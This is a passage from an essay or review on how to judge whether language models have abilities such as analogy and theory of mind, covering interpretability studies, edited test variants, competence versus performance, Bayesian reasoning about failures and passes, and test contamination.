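Taylor Webb, a co-author of that study, also led the research that credited GPT-3 with analogical reasoning. He later worked with Yang, Campbell and others to look for a mechanism behind such reasoning in Llama3-70B (*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025). They gave the model two complete ABA or ABB patterns of random tokens and an unfinished third, which it completed correctly 95% of the time.

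The researchers describe three groups of attention heads. Heads in early layers mark a token's role in the pattern, heads in middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers fetch the token that has that role. To show that the first group tracks roles and not words, the researchers compared patterns like "lamp tree lamp" and "tree lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but the last token repeats the first token in one and the second token in the other. Copying these heads' output from a prompt with one pattern into a prompt with the other moved the model toward the answer that fits the copied pattern. As the researchers switched off the most important heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all the heads were off.

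Yang and colleagues conclude that the model processes something like symbols, which are imperfect because the heads' outputs still carry some information about the particular tokens. Because the tokens were random, the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. However, the researchers didn't test rearranged alphabets, and both of their rules depend only on whether two tokens are the same. Models also had much less trouble with altered letter strings when they only had to recognize sameness than when the rule depended on an order, as "next" and "previous" do. The internal and behavioral results are therefore compatible, and finding a mechanism for sameness doesn't show that models have a general capacity for analogy.

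### A missing concept of "next"

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, looked for representations of concepts in Llama 3.1 that stay the same when the form of the question changes. For example, they asked for antonyms in English, in French and as multiple-choice questions. A few attention heads produced similar activity for the same concept in all three forms, and the researchers call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. On a scale where 1 means that activity depends only on the concept, the best head scored 0.75 for verbal concepts. No head scored above 0.16 for "next" and "previous", although the larger Llama 3.1 model correctly answered 98% of questions such as which day follows Monday.

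They then gave the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, some of Lewis and Mitchell's letter-string problems, using 20 prompts for each alphabet. It solved 35% with the ordinary alphabet, 10% with two letters out of place, 5% with five, and none with ten or twenty. Its internal activity formed a separate cluster for each task rather than a shared cluster for "next". The study used the same problems that caused the dispute over analogies, and its internal measurements agree with the behavioral results. The model appears to have learned the order of particular lists without a general concept of succession that it can apply to a new one.

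But this explanation is less well supported than those based on interventions. Opiełka and colleagues didn't show that the lack of a shared concept caused the wrong answers, and their method can miss concepts that the model encodes in a more complicated way. The model also failed most of the problems even with the ordinary alphabet.

An earlier study found that, for verbal concepts, the concept vector could be right when the model's answer was wrong. The follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), reports that the attention heads that represent a concept consistently are mostly not the heads that drive the answer. In the four models tested, the top 20 heads of each kind had between 0 and 4 in common.

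In one example, a prompt mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty", which Llama 3.1 70B tended to translate into French. The researchers tried to steer the model toward the antonym by adding activity taken from other antonym questions. The table shows what each kind of activity made more likely.

| Source of the activity | Heads that drive answers | Heads that represent the concept |
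|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French questions | Beginnings of French words for "sweet" | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The heads that drive answers thus carried the format of the question as well as the concept. In Yang's results, the heads that predict the next role in a pattern are largely the same kind of head, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two measures. They may therefore depend on how the prompt presents the pattern, even if they handle arbitrary tokens well. Yang's experiments used a single format, so repeating them with the same rules in several formats would show how abstract the mechanism is.

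## Whether failing a variant shows that the ability is absent

GPT-4 passed the classic false-belief stories and then failed when the mislabeled container was transparent. It is tempting to conclude that it never had theory of mind. Written out in full, the argument for that conclusion goes like this:

1. Whoever has the ability solves trivial variants of the tasks that require it.
2. This variant is trivial, and solving it takes nothing more than the ability.
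3. The model fails the variant.
4. Nothing else explains the failure.
5. So the model lacks the ability.

The fourth premise is necessary because the first three do not always hold. Even solvers that have the ability sometimes fail, so anyone who uses the argument has to rule out other causes of failure.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this reasoning the robustness strategy and set out a weaker version of it. They imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on tests from other instructors. The tutor starts to suspect that the student cheated or memorized questions that the tutor reuses. In the same way, a failed variant should lower our confidence that a model has an ability, because the ability no longer best explains the model's earlier successes. Ullman was similarly cautious about GPT-3.5, answering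 "Probably not" to the question of whether theory of mind had emerged in language models.

### Slips and partial abilities

People who clearly have an ability sometimes fail easy tasks that require it. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them alone, which is impossible. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that psychologists conclude from this that people use a rule of thumb that misleads them in some situations, not that they are incapable of judging such probabilities. Early or smaller language models often answered "two" to the Moses question as well, and it would be odd to judge them more harshly than people for the same mistake.

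People also did badly on some of the altered tasks. They failed half of the edited false-belief stories and solved only about 36% of the letter-string problems that added one complication to an altered alphabet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or judging animals and machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives an example from grammar, where a critic might expect near-perfect accuracy from a neural network but dismiss people's mistakes as slips.

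The argument also treats an ability as something a model either has or lacks. After a one-sentence instruction, GPT-4 got 38.6% of base-9 sums right, which is far more than a solver limited to base 10 would get but far less than one that can reliably add in any base. It is more useful here to ask under what conditions GPT-4 adds correctly than whether it "can add".

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) developed a statistical method that estimates how strong each of a system's capabilities is, rather than judging it present or absent. They assume that each result depends on several capabilities and on the features of the task, and they infer the capabilities from many results. They tried the method on 68 entrants in a contest for AI agents based on animal-cognition tests, and on 30 artificial agents that took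 a test of object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist. A failure lowers the estimates of the capabilities the task relied on, and results on other tasks help to show which one was weak.

### When one failure outweighs a hundred successes

Ullman imagines a multiplying machine that gives a hundred right answers to products such as 3 × 7 but fails on 213 × 261. He argues that the failure should outweigh the right answers.

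No number of easy products can distinguish a machine that multiplies from one that looks up answers in a table, because both would get them all right. The two machines should differ only on the long product, so it provides nearly all the evidence. Ullman's rule is right in this case because the long product separates the two explanations. A failure on an item that both machines are equally likely to get wrong deserves no special weight.

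However, 213 × 261 is not a trivial variant of 3 × 7. The usual method takes nine one-digit products, which give 213, 12,780 and 42,600, and then adds these to get 55,593. People who know how to multiply often get such a product wrong without pencil and paper. Somebody who answers 54,593 has probably forgotten to carry a 1 from the hundreds column, which is evidence that they used the method. So it matters which wrong answer a solver gives. When GPT-3.5 answered "chocolate" about the transparent bag, the failure was informative because a model that just followed the label would give that answer.

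The rule is also easy to abuse. If a model fails 5% of items at random, a researcher who tries 20 edits has a 64% chance of finding at least one failure. An isolated failure means little unless the researcher also reports how many edits the model handled correctly.

### Demands that come with the edit

A seemingly trivial edit may make a task require something besides the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish such auxiliary demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, but it is still a test of arithmetic. Turning the sum into a word problem adds a demand, because the solver also has to understand the story. By this standard, 213 × 261 is a harder test of multiplication, while the transparent bag adds a demand to a test of theory of mind.

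Hu and Frank tested whether such demands hide models' abilities, especially in weaker models, as they do in young children. They measured four abilities, each in two ways, in 13 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

| Ability | Method with lower demands | Method with higher demands |
|---|---|---|
| Completing digit matrices | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Have the model write the answer |
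| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | Have the model write the answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Measure the word's probability after the passage | Ask which word comes next and measure the word's probability |
| Recognizing grammatical sentences | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more grammatical |

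Models generally did better with the lower-demand method, and the advantage tended to shrink as models got larger. This relationship with size was statistically significant for every ability except resisting a tempting answer. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on digit matrices and word prediction at ten points during its training. The lower-demand methods revealed both abilities earlier.

Guessing alone could produce a larger gap between choosing and writing an answer for weaker models, because a model that knows nothing will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write it by luck. The word-prediction result doesn't have this problem, because both methods measured the probability of the same word. It is good evidence that just phrasing a task as a question can hide what a small model can do. The study didn't include any models fine-tuned to follow instructions,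 so it doesn't show how much of GPT-4's trouble with edited stories had a similar cause.

Ullman later accepted much of this point. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, he, Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa return to his transparent bag example. They argue that if a model or a person fails because they don't know what "transparent" means, we should hesitate to blame a lack of theory of mind. They expect the problem to get worse, since finding mistakes in better models requires more complicated items, which add other demands. But they also note that models did significantly worse than people on the edited stories. The extra demands may affect models more than people, or the models may have an additional weakness.

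### Faulty items and unstable answers

Sometimes a model is marked wrong because the official answer is faulty. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people a sample of 30 items from each of nine benchmarks. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. That benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

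Ying and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks on subjective matters such as irony and morality, so the official answers to arithmetic problems are probably much more reliable than the answers in these benchmarks. But two of the nine benchmarks test theory of mind, and a model that "fails" an item in them may be giving the answer most people would give.

People can disagree about an item because the story leaves the answer open or because they understand the question differently, and Ying and colleagues want researchers to establish which. If two readers of the story about Adu's flower disagree because one takes the question to be about the moment he walks in, their answers are not evidence of how well they track beliefs.

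Even a true and apparently harmless addition can change how people read a story. Hu, Sosa and Ullman imagine adding to the transparent-bag story the detail that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag. That is true of most closed bags, so a reader may wonder why the writer mentions it and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label.

An apparent failure may also not be a real one. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the cause may be random variation, ambiguous wording or a scoring program that misread the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a model without instruction training may also fail to reply in the required format even though it assigns the right answer the highest probability. Researchers can deal with most of these problems by using many items,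 repeating each one and checking the probabilities where possible. GPT-4's failures on transparent containers recurred across many stories and repeated answers, so there is little doubt that they are real.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the distinction with everyday mistakes. A native English speaker who knows the grammar may still say "I swimmed yesterday" or get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses, because attention and memory are limited. An English speaker who doesn't understand Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language.

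Research on infants shows why failing a task should be distinguished from lacking the ability it tests. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float without support, they stared longer than they did at supported ones. This suggests that they expected the objects to fall, and that they drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

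Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should make similar allowances. One way is to give machines human limits. Changes to a picture too small for people to see can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a simulated human retina in front of the classifiers, it took larger changes to fool them, and people who saw the pictures briefly were fooled too. Another way is to give people the limits of machines. Some classifiers, which can only choose from a fixed list of labels, call a pattern of visual noise a "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the classifiers more often than chance. Where neither approach works, Firestone suggests giving people and machines each a version of the task that suits them, as psychologists do when they reward children with stickers and adults with money.

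Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions, which avoids the question of whether a model "knows" anything. In their view, researchers readily accept that a model can succeed without competence but often overlook that it can fail despite having it. They call this mistake auxiliary oversight and regard it as a bias in favor of humans. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise reports that researchers often take bad performance as proof that a model lacks competence.

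Millière and Rathkopf give an example from grammar. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no examples. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, language models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

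A model may also fail because it did too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds it preferred "jars", and after more rounds it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks".

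Competing processes inside a model can also cause errors. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic formed a general method for the sums, but answers they had memorized earlier interfered with it until further training removed the memorized answers. Something similar may have happened in the earlier study of Llama, where the model's internal representation of a concept could be right even when its answer was wrong.

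*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) disputes that the distinction applies to language models. It argues that people struggle with deeply nested sentences because their working memory is limited, and that nothing suggests more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences. Lampinen's result doesn't directly contradict this, because he gave the models examples, not more time or memory. But it does show that the models could do better on nested sentences than their scores suggested, so those scores alone didn't show that the ability was absent. More computation is known to help on other tasks. GPT-5.4, for instance, solved more letter-string problems at higher reasoning effort.

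### When every failure has an excuse

Sceptics reasonably object that if a defender can blame any failure on the format, the wording or a lack of computation, no result could count against the claim that the model has the ability. The phrase "ideal conditions" is particularly flexible, because with enough help the model may have little left to work out. For example, when PaLM 2 inferred causes by answering eight prepared questions, people had already done much of the thinking.

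Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that the failures do show that the ability is absent. He accepts that people make mistakes because of lapses of attention or limited memory, but says that language models fail because they learn superficial rules of thumb instead of the structure of a problem. He points to failures in many areas, including edited false-belief stories, word problems with irrelevant sentences and paraphrased questions.

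His best example is an experiment in which researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to solve logic problems. It was almost perfect on new problems generated in the same way as its training problems. When the researchers used a slightly different procedure to generate problems of the same type, its score fell, nearly to chance on the harder ones. People couldn't see any general difference between the two sets, but the researchers identified statistical patterns that BERT had used and that were missing from the second set. An auxiliary demand is unlikely to explain the drop, since both sets required the same reasoning in the same form and there is direct evidence of a shortcut.

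Most of Fodor's other evidence is harder to interpret. Ambiguous sentences probably caused much of the drop in performance on the altered word problems, and the edited stories added demands. His claim about people also needs more support, because human mistakes can be systematic too. The Moses question repeatedly fools people in the same way, so a consistent error doesn't prove that a solver has only rules of thumb.

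Fodor also doubted that reasoning models would overcome these limits. In February 2025 there was little independent evidence either way. Since then, reasoning models have solved most of the disguised planning problems and shuffled-alphabet analogies that earlier models failed, and Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Fodor was right that failures would continue, but the general claim that such models only imitate reasoning steps from their training text is now very hard to defend.

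Researchers can answer the sceptic's complaint by testing each excuse. If an extra demand caused a failure, the model should succeed once the demand is gone. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, measures this by comparing a model's accuracy on a task without help, when given correct results for the necessary earlier steps, and when given incorrect ones. If the earlier steps were the problem, supplying correct results should raise accuracy.

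SCALPEL did much the same for transparent containers by supplying the inference that GPT-4 seemed to miss. Researchers who supply a step this way have to make sure it doesn't give away the answer, as SCALPEL's most successful sentence nearly did.

A difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested doesn't always explain a failure. Trouble with counting may explain some of GPT-4's mistakes with a shuffled alphabet, but it can't explain why the model did so much worse when the blank in a digit matrix moved. Firestone gives two more cases where such explanations weren't enough. Chimpanzees don't have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. In the other case, nine image-recognition networks scored at or near chance at deciding whether two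 shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. The images were simple, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so Firestone concludes that these networks really did lack something.

### How much one failure should count

Some made-up numbers show how much the possible excuses matter. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model has an ability or relies on a shortcut. A model that relies on the shortcut fails a certain variant 90% of the time. A model with the ability fails it with probability *a*. If we see one failure, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model has the ability:

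0.5*a* / (0.5*a* + 0.5 × 0.9) = *a* / (*a* + 0.9)

If a model with the ability would fail the variant 20% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 18%. If the variant adds a demand and such a model would fail 60% of the time, the probability falls only to 40%, so the failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent. People failed about half of the edited false-belief stories in one study. Using their failure rate for *a*, the rate at which an able model fails, would give 36%, although an able model need not fail as often as people do.

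The conclusion drawn from a failed variant also depends on what one assumed before the test. Ullman recommends starting with a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind, because people are quick to see minds where there are none.

| Probability of the ability before the test | After one failure, if an able model fails 20% | After one failure, if an able model fails 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 7% |
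| 50% | 18% | 40% |
| 90% | 67% | 86% |

A sceptic who starts with a 10% credence that the model has the ability will remain confident that it doesn't after either failure, but mostly because of that starting point. Someone who starts at 90% will still think the model probably has the ability. People who agree about an experiment can therefore reach different conclusions from it, which may partly explain why these disputes last so long.

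Repeating the test helps if the failures are independent. Four independent failures on variants with an added demand would lower the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 16%, slightly lower than a single failure on a clean variant would. But four stories about transparent containers aren't independent, because a model that doesn't infer that a person can see what's inside will fail all of them. Using variants with different demands is more informative than writing more stories with the same demand.

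These calculations leave out partial abilities, and nobody knows the true failure rates. The calculations are still useful for working out what a better experiment would have to measure.

### What a refuting variant needs

Failing a variant is strong evidence against an ability only if a solver relying on a shortcut would usually get the variant wrong and a solver with the ability would usually get it right. Four things help to establish that a solver with the ability would usually succeed.

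Human data give a rough idea of how often solvers who have the ability still fail. Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend collecting these data instead of assuming that people would get everything right. The people tested should get about as much instruction, practice and time as the model, or the comparison will be misleading in the way Lampinen found.

**A comprehension check** can rule out a specific alternative explanation for a failure. Suppose a model that has the ability fails to meet the added demand half the time. It always gives a wrong answer in those cases, and does so 20% of the time when it meets the demand. Its overall failure rate is 60%, as in the example above. If a check shows that the model has met the demand, the relevant failure rate is 20%, and a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability to 18% instead of 40%. This assumes that passing the check is equally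 likely with or without the ability, and that the model uses what it understood when it answers the main question.

**Matched demands** mean that the original and the variant require the same things apart from the ability. The original popcorn story doesn't mention what the bag is made of. A better comparison would describe the bag as opaque plastic in one version and clear plastic in the other, so the solver has to consider the material both times. This wouldn't remove the demand, but it would let researchers distinguish a model that ignored the material from one that did worse on longer stories.

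The altered task needs **an undisputed answer**, because otherwise a solver who has the ability may have good reason to give an answer that is marked wrong. The best evidence that an answer is undisputed is that nearly all careful readers agree on it, or that a program can check it.

Few of the experiments on altered tasks meet all four conditions.

| Altered task | Human data | Comprehension check | Matched demands | Undisputed answer |
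|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ullman's transparent bag | Only in later studies | No | No, adds an inference about seeing | Mostly |
| Addition in base 9 | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Letter strings in a changed alphabet | Yes | Yes | Disputed because of counting | No, other rules can fit |
| Tower of Hanoi with eight disks | No | Models solved smaller towers | No, requires many more moves | Yes |
| Digit matrix with the blank moved | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

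The digit matrix comes closest to showing that an ability is absent. Moving the blank didn't make the problem harder for people, so GPT-4's drop from 81% to about 48% is strong evidence against the claim that it completed the original matrices by a method that works for any layout. But GPT-4 still completed nearly half of the altered matrices, which a solver with no grasp of the patterns would not have done. The failure therefore shows that its ability was narrower than its original score suggested, not that it was absent.

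## Whether passing the variants shows that the ability is present

Reasoning models now solve most of the edited false-belief stories, but a pass can mislead as much as a failure. In his 2023 preprint, Kosinski considered whether language models succeeded because they had theory of mind or because they used patterns in language that nobody knew about. He called the second explanation "quite extraordinary", since the psychologists who wrote the tests presumably hadn't noticed such patterns. He also asked how we can be sure that people don't pass without theory of mind if a machine can. On this view, anyone who denies that the models have theory of mind has to re-examine decades of research on children.

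Ullman first replied that the dilemma was premature, because GPT-3.5 failed his edits. But he expected later models to pass, so he also argued that a test can be valid for children and not for machines, because people judge minds by the process behind the behavior as well as by the behavior. For example, it would be rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day", but not to ignore a recording of the same words triggered by a sensor.

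The idea comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which defines psychologism as the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave identically in every situation, including ones that never arise, and still differ in whether their behavior is intelligent. Block's example is a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation possible within a limited time. It answers as an intelligent person would, but only by looking up replies. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later response, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

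Nobody could build Block's machine, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10<sup>300</sup> sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A language model has to use something far more compact than a complete table, so the realistic worry is that its method works on the kinds of story researchers usually write and fails on others.

### What is known about the process

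Ullman's solution requires some knowledge of the process that the test itself doesn't provide. He mentions that children receive far less language than models do, and that there is reason to think children are structured differently. The first difference is important because a four-year-old who passes the Sally–Anne test hasn't read hundreds of versions of it with the answers. Similarly, an eye chart measures eyesight only in people who haven't memorized the letters.

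However, psychologists know less about how children pass these tests than Ullman's argument suggests. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, which he wrote with two colleagues, describes several competing proposals. People may use a theory of how mental states lead to actions, imagine what they would decide in the other person's place, or infer a mental state directly from visible features. Some children may even pass by reasoning about what a character saw, without any idea of belief. The better reason to trust the tests with children is that they are part of a large body of research that also uses other methods, and that children grow into adults who clearly reason about beliefs.

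Researchers can also test Kosinski's suggestion that people might rely on language patterns. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes how Trott and colleagues gave people a written false-belief task and used GPT-3's probabilities to measure how strongly the statistics of language favored each answer. If those statistics explained people's answers, exposure to language might be enough to produce theory of mind. If the character's knowledge also affected people's answers in ways the statistics couldn't explain, people must be using something else as well. According to Hu, Sosa and Ullman, GPT-3 did not explain human behavior well. This counts against the second half of the dilemma, although a stronger model might explain more.

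Experiments on the internal activity of some open models have found direct evidence that they use information about who saw what, though largely by a method that also handles outdated photographs. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, compare the neural basis and development of the human ability with those of its counterpart in models. They conclude that the performance is similar but the internal processes are fundamentally different, and call what the models have "artificial theory of mind". Kosinski's dilemma does not include this third option.

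A model can predict well without representing the process behind what it predicts. The small networks that Li and Webb trained on three-token patterns made almost perfect predictions on familiar kinds of item, whether or not they represented the rule behind the patterns. Kosinski's later claim to PsyPost, that a model that predicts human behavior must model the psychological processes that produce it, is therefore too strong.

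### The same answers or the same method

Hu, Sosa and Ullman think the dispute continues partly because people mean different things by "having" theory of mind. They distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The model gives the same answers as people about mental states.
2. It reaches them by the same computation.
3. That computation uses a theory of how mental states cause actions, and works backwards from actions to mental states.

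They illustrate the gap between the first two with a robot that takes the mirror test. A child or animal with a red dot on its forehead passes this test if it sees its reflection and touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognizes itself or that the test is useless for children.

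Hu, Sosa and Ullman say that most of the positive evidence about language models concerns the first claim and most of the negative evidence concerns the second. Kosinski and Ullman could therefore both be right about GPT-3.5, which gave the expected answers to the classic stories but probably reached them by a different method.

The third claim has a mathematical form, based on Bayes' rule:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

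For example, an observer might think it equally likely that John believes his cat is in the basket and that he believes it is in the box. If John walks to the place he has in mind 90% of the time and to the other place otherwise, then seeing him walk to the basket raises the probability that he believes the cat is there from 50% to 90%. The main questions in the classic tests go in the other direction, from what John saw to what he believes or where he will look. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence for the third claim, even in children.

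Hu, Sosa and Ullman want tests to focus on computation. But requiring a model to use the same computation as people seems too strict. A calculator multiplies without using the method taught in school, and people sometimes use a lookup table, as when they remember that 7 × 8 is 56. A better requirement is that the method works in all the cases the ability is supposed to cover.

One of the benchmarks they recommend, AGENT, tests for this. A system can learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. It then has to apply the same principle to scenes that look different, in which the character goes through a hole in a barrier.

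Kosinski argues in the revised version of his study that the distinction between having theory of mind and behaving as if one had it is largely meaningless in practice. That would be true if a model behaved as if it had theory of mind in every situation. But nobody can test every situation, and the process that produces the model's behavior determines what it will do in the untested ones.

### When variants become training data

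In 2023, Ullman foresaw that developers would train on published edits. Hu, Sosa and Ullman call this problem "training away". They imagine a multiplication program that consists of a lookup table. Whenever it gets a product wrong, someone adds the right answer to the table. Its score keeps rising, but it never learns to multiply.

Training on published variants can make a pass much weaker evidence of the ability. In the earlier example, a model with the ability passes the variant 80% of the time, and a model with a shortcut passes 10% of the time. If both kinds of model seem equally likely at first, a pass raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 89%. If training lets the shortcut model pass 70% of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 53%.

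A model trained on such stories may still have the ability. Kosinski considers exposure to similar stories central to his argument that the ability emerges from training on text. He adds that a model would need something like theory of mind to adapt a memorized solution to his true-belief controls and reversed stories. That argument was reasonable for GPT-4 in June 2023, but it is weaker for later models, whose training data may include the controls and Ullman's edits along with explanations of the right answers.

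Passing a test with newly written stories is some evidence of the ability, because a model can't have memorized answers to stories that didn't exist during its training. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026), Street, Siy and colleagues wrote a new test by hand and gave it to five models and a new sample of adults. The questions involve nested mental states, as in "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 performed about as well as adults overall and better on questions with six levels. It may have done better on those because people easily lose track of such sentences, while a model can refer back to the whole text.

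A program can generate as many new stories as a researcher wants. Ullman's objection still applies, because developers can train a model on stories from the same program, and the model might then learn what those stories have in common, as BERT did with logic problems. Stories from a second program that was written independently and kept private would therefore provide better evidence than more stories from the first.

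Test items are hard to keep private when a model runs on a company's servers. The researcher has to send the company every question, and the company may later train on it, so a new item is certain to be new only the first time it is used. Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend using open models, which don't change after the researcher downloads them. This solves the problem for research on how models work, but researchers can't use it to find out whether the latest closed model has an ability.

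### Simple explanations and converging evidence

In their letter to PNAS, Pang and colleagues liken the problem to one in animal research. Under Morgan's canon, researchers should explain an animal's behavior by "lower" psychological faculties instead of "higher" ones where possible. Pang and colleagues concede that the canon may lack justification but warn against overlooking associative learning, which even simple electronic circuits can achieve. People with theory of mind wrote the models' training text and rated their answers, so the models might pass the tests just by using patterns in that material.

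The canon is hard to apply to language models, because it isn't obvious which explanation is simpler. A single rule about who knows what may be simpler than a collection of associations that happens to give all 16 right answers in one of Kosinski's tasks.

More usefully, Pang and colleagues also recommend studying language models the way researchers study children and animals, by gradually building a case from different experiments that each rule out some alternative explanations. They think it is premature to credit models with theory of mind until such a case has been built, but they don't claim that models can't have it.

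Two tests provide converging evidence of an ability only if a shortcut that works on one is unlikely to work on the other. Kosinski found a correlation of 0.98 between his 11 models' scores on the contents tasks and the transfer tasks, which he takes as a sign that a single ability produces both. But the models ranged from GPT-1, which solved nothing, to GPT-4, and scores on almost any two language tests would be closely correlated across such a range.

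Tests of what models do with their predictions meet that condition better than more questions about beliefs. Riemer and colleagues reported in 2025 that models predicted an opponent would always play rock but failed to play paper every time, which would have won every round. Hu, Sosa and Ullman cite a similar finding from 2023, in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track beliefs in social situations but had trouble working out the resulting actions. The models in these studies had at least part of the ability, since they made the right predictions. A test of predictions alone would have missed their difficulty in using those predictions to choose actions, which is what matters in a game or a negotiation.

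### Whether a pass can count for nothing

Some critics go further than Pang and colleagues. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) examines a rule he finds in the work of Emily Bender, Gary Marcus and others, that behavior is not evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability, such as a connection between the system's words and the world. The rule is meant to protect people from their tendency to see minds everywhere.

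Rushing rejects the crudest version of the rule, that passes never count for an ability but failures always count against it, because our confidence before a test should equal the average confidence we expect to have after it. If a failure would lower our confidence and a pass would leave it unchanged, we can expect, before running the test, to end up less confident on average, so we should already be less confident.

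A more careful version counts a pass as evidence of the ability once we know that the system has the relevant theoretical feature. Rushing proves that this version has an absurd consequence. The table illustrates his proof with made-up probabilities that a system has the ability.

| | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| With the theoretical feature | 80% | 60% |
| Without the feature | 20% | 10% |

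In both rows, a pass makes the ability more likely. But the rule also requires a pass to make no difference when we don't know whether the system has the feature. Suppose the probability of the ability must then be 50% after either result. After a pass, the probability is 80% with the feature and 20% without it, which averages to 50% only if there is a 50% chance that the system has the feature. After a failure, the figures are 60% and 10%, which average to 50% only if that chance is 80%. Failing the test therefore makes the feature more likely. As Rushing puts it, a trash can would become more likely to have the feature that understanding requires by not answering our questions, and a student would become less likely to have it by answering them.

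Changing the rule so that a pass counts for very little doesn't help much. If a pass raises the probability of the ability by only one percentage point, and passing and failing are equally likely, the 80% in this example falls to 76%. Rushing shows that the problem usually remains unless we expect nearly everything to pass.

His argument doesn't apply to every sceptic. Someone can consistently say that a pass on a *particular* test is worthless as evidence because the answers were in the training data. Such a pass would be worthless whether or not the model had the feature, so there is no contradiction. Ullman's strong presumption against theory of mind is also consistent, because a low starting probability can still rise.

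Rushing recommends asking how the behavior would arise under each plausible account of how a system works, and how likely each account is. Unexpected behavior should then change our confidence in the accounts. If a theory implies that training on text can't produce a model that tracks what people know, and a model passes tests that use new stories with an unfamiliar structure, the result is evidence against the theory as well as for the ability.
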